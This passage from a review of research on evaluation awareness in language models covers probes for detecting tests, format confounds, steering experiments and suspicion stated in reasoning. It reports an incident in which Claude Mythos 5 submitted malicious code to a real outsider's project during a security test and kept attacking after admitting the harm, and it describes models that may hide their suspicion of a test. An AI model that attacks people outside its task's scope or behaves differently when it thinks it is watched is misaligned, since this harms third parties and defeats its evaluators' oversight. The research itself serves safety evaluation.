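| Questions from three standard benchmarks | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Test | Conversation | 0% | 100% |
| Users' messages | Real use | Conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe relied almost entirely on format. It classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests and missed every conversational test. It responded to layout rather than formal writing, since it classified almost none of the messages as tests when DeepSeek gave them an academic tone but no benchmark layout.

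Some of the rewritten questions accidentally included an answer, which hid part of the effect. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

After retraining, the error on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%, and the probe identified every conversational test. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the underlying concept when it can't use format as a shortcut.

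### What the retrained probe may have learned

That conclusion depends on whether the two unusual groups of prompts are labeled correctly. The rewritten messages count as real use only because real users wrote the originals. Few people would send a chatbot a question with four lettered answers, and a sensible reader would guess that such a question came from a test. It is debatable whether the standard probe was wrong to classify these messages as tests.

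MuTual has the opposite problem. Devbunova, who calls it a proxy, kept only the first turn of each dialogue, which removes most of the conversation the model is supposed to reason about. The remaining line could be an ordinary remark, and nothing shows that it belongs to a test.

This makes the retrained probe's perfect score on MuTual suspicious. If the lines contain no evidence of a test, the probe must have used something else to identify them. It could have learned what MuTual dialogues look like, because every conversational test in the training and held-out examples came from that dataset, and all the users' messages came from another. It could also have used length, since the MuTual lines were shorter than the other prompts, or traces of DeepSeek's style that the rewritten messages may have shared.

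A transfer test, which checks the probe on datasets not used to train it, could help separate these explanations. Devbunova ran one with 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of the prompts as a test. The prompts resemble what a malicious user might send, so a model could easily take them for real, but a probe that had learned to detect tests in general should probably have caught some of them. Devbunova's case against the standard probe is much stronger than the case for the retrained one.

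### Thirty-seven open models

A model's own answers may also depend on format. Nayan and colleagues gave 500 of Needham's chat conversations to 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and 24 of them did better than chance. Qwen3-14B did best, with an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Post-training mattered more than size. It raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by about 0.07.

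The researchers then gave 32 of the models Devbunova's prompts, and the best AUC fell from 0.714 to 0.622. The lower score came from a different and much smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, so the results for individual models are more informative. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both about chance. Both models classified more than 90% of the genuine benchmark questions as tests, but also nearly all the rewritten messages. They evidently relied on layout, though the doubts about Devbunova's labels apply here as well.

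Labels are also a problem in another experiment by Nayan and colleagues, which used questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The model had to classify each prompt as coming from testing or from real use. The researchers began every prompt with a passage stating that the AI was in a test and that training could change its values. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, yet a probe of its activations still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that the passage disrupted the model's answers but not its internal representation.

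The details suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model read that it was in a test and answered accordingly. Its accuracy rose slightly on the test prompts and dropped by 52.5 percentage points on the real-use prompts. This does not clearly show that the model lost track of whether it was being tested. The probe could have kept relying on the original wording, which the added passage left intact.

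Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness and related behaviour across the models, and only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. Models that were better at sorting transcripts changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing of the request changed (a correlation of −0.79), and model size did not explain this. Sorting ability was not significantly correlated with scores on Devbunova's prompts (−0.18) or with how well a probe could separate a model's activations (−0.11). Some of these correlations may be weak because many models performed close to chance, which leaves little real variation to compare. Still, a researcher could not use a model's score on one of these measures to predict its score on most of the others.

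### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

A model might detect a test without mentioning it, and even a model that mentions the test might not change its behavior. Heidari and colleagues studied both whether six open models detected tests and whether they said so. They found a direction in each model's activations that separated prompts announcing a real user from prompts announcing an AI evaluator. In at least one layer of every model, the same direction also separated ordinary chat messages from the prompts in MASK, a test of honesty, with an AUC above 0.7. But when each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, at least 93.9% of its responses gave no sign that it suspected a test.

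The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses mentioned a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted better. However, every prompt in this comparison was a test, so the signal could not reflect a difference between tests and real use, and few responses voiced suspicion. When the researchers pushed the models' activations towards the "evaluator" end of the direction, the models mentioned tests more often. The direction can therefore influence what a model says, even if it seldom does so in normal use.

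Acting on the information is a further step, and it does not always go the way one would expect. Nayan and colleagues added short statements to 200 harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied:

| Statement added to the request | Average rate of compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

The models complied less often after reading that the situation was real, and the drop was about as large as when they read about a grader. If they had been refusing mainly because they suspected a test, they should have complied more often. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes a model more cautious.

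The same group shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along a direction that separates "test" from "real use". Shifting them towards "real use" made the model safer, while shifting them towards "test" made harmful requests more likely to succeed, which is again the opposite of what evaluators usually fear. The success rate changed by 7.5 percentage points, and equally large random changes to the activations had no such effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but it comes from one small model, and the direction may represent more than the difference between a test and real use.

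### Suspicion in written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can see whether it mentions a test. Li and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about tests in up to a third of the runs in one set of experiments, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

In 2026, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff examined whether a model's remarks that it may be being tested change the answer that follows. They gave eight open models 500 questions on each of four subjects: harmful requests, temptations to misbehave, moral dilemmas and political opinions. About a third of the way through some of the models' reasoning, they inserted a sentence expressing suspicion of a test and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted a reflective sentence unrelated to tests. In other cases, they cut the reasoning off just before a suspicious remark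 and had the model regenerate the rest until it finished without one.

Inserting suspicion changed almost nothing, and removing it had only small effects. When the researchers did not edit the reasoning, responses with and without suspicion differed by at most 3.7 percentage points. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which distinguishes recognising a test from being inclined to act on it, likewise describes the effect Knecht's group found as limited. It also cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%.

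Suspicion of being tested had more effect when the researchers inserted it at the start of the reasoning, where it made noncommittal answers to political questions 11.3 percentage points more common. Models may therefore settle on an answer early and express suspicion afterwards, in which case the stated suspicion is poor evidence of what produced the answer.

The small averages do not rule out a larger effect in other settings. The models rarely gave harmful answers, so suspicion had little room to improve their behaviour. When the researchers removed a suspicious remark, the model often wrote another one, so whatever prompted the first may still have been there. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning about a test could reduce covert misbehaviour, and removing that reasoning could increase it. Those tests gave models a chance to act secretly against instructions,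 so a model that recognised one had a much clearer reason to change its behaviour than a model that recognised a question about politics as a test.

### Learning that a target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by having it try to retrieve data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the software project of a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and it referred to such people as "personas". The model was right that it was in a test, but it mistook people outside the test for part of it.

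In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether better information would have stopped the attack. They started the simulation just before the model submitted the code, with a summary in place of the record of its earlier work, as developers commonly do in long tasks. They made versions of the summary with up to 16 added pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. From each version, they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the maintainer.

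With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 edits. Attacks became rare only when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The information about the maintainer affected the model's answers but had no visible effect on its behavior.

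The question may have caused the gap between the models' answers and their actions by drawing attention to something that the model was not considering as it worked. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The size of the gap also depended on the question's wording. Six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where they said that an attack would harm a real person, but only three showed a clear gap when the question was whether the maintainer was real.

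Mythos 5 may also have suspected, correctly, that the replay was a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it so often noticed that they were simulated. But Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Its most common argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. It sometimes even treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world. Every invalid argument that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue, which they describe as a form of motivated reasoning.

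The group then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Newer Claude models tried this attack far less often, and Opus 5.5 never did, but they also suspected an alignment evaluation much more often. They could have behaved better because they were better trained or just because they were better at detecting tests.

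Believing that it is being tested can make a model more or less likely to attack, depending on what it thinks the test is for. A model may attack if it believes it is solving a puzzle in an artificial world where nobody can get hurt, but hold back if it believes someone is checking its conduct. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. A single score for whether a model thinks it is in a test would not show what it thinks the test is for.

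### Comparing tests with real traffic

Developers can check how realistic their tests are by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during those tests and during ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment evaluations as in real traffic. In tests that simulated real use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

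One way to build a more realistic test is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. This controls for format much better than a benchmark, because a real user wrote the questions. But some cues remain: even when Li and colleagues replaced as many as nine messages at the end of a conversation, the style of the model that had written the earlier replies still affected how much the conversation looked like a test.

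*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same comparison to a newer model. Beam mentioned tests about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in ordinary use. The exception was a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, which may have looked more contrived. The developers caution that a model can notice a test without mentioning it, so matching rates do not prove that Beam failed to notice the tests. A model that had learned during post-training not to mention its suspicions would also pass this check.
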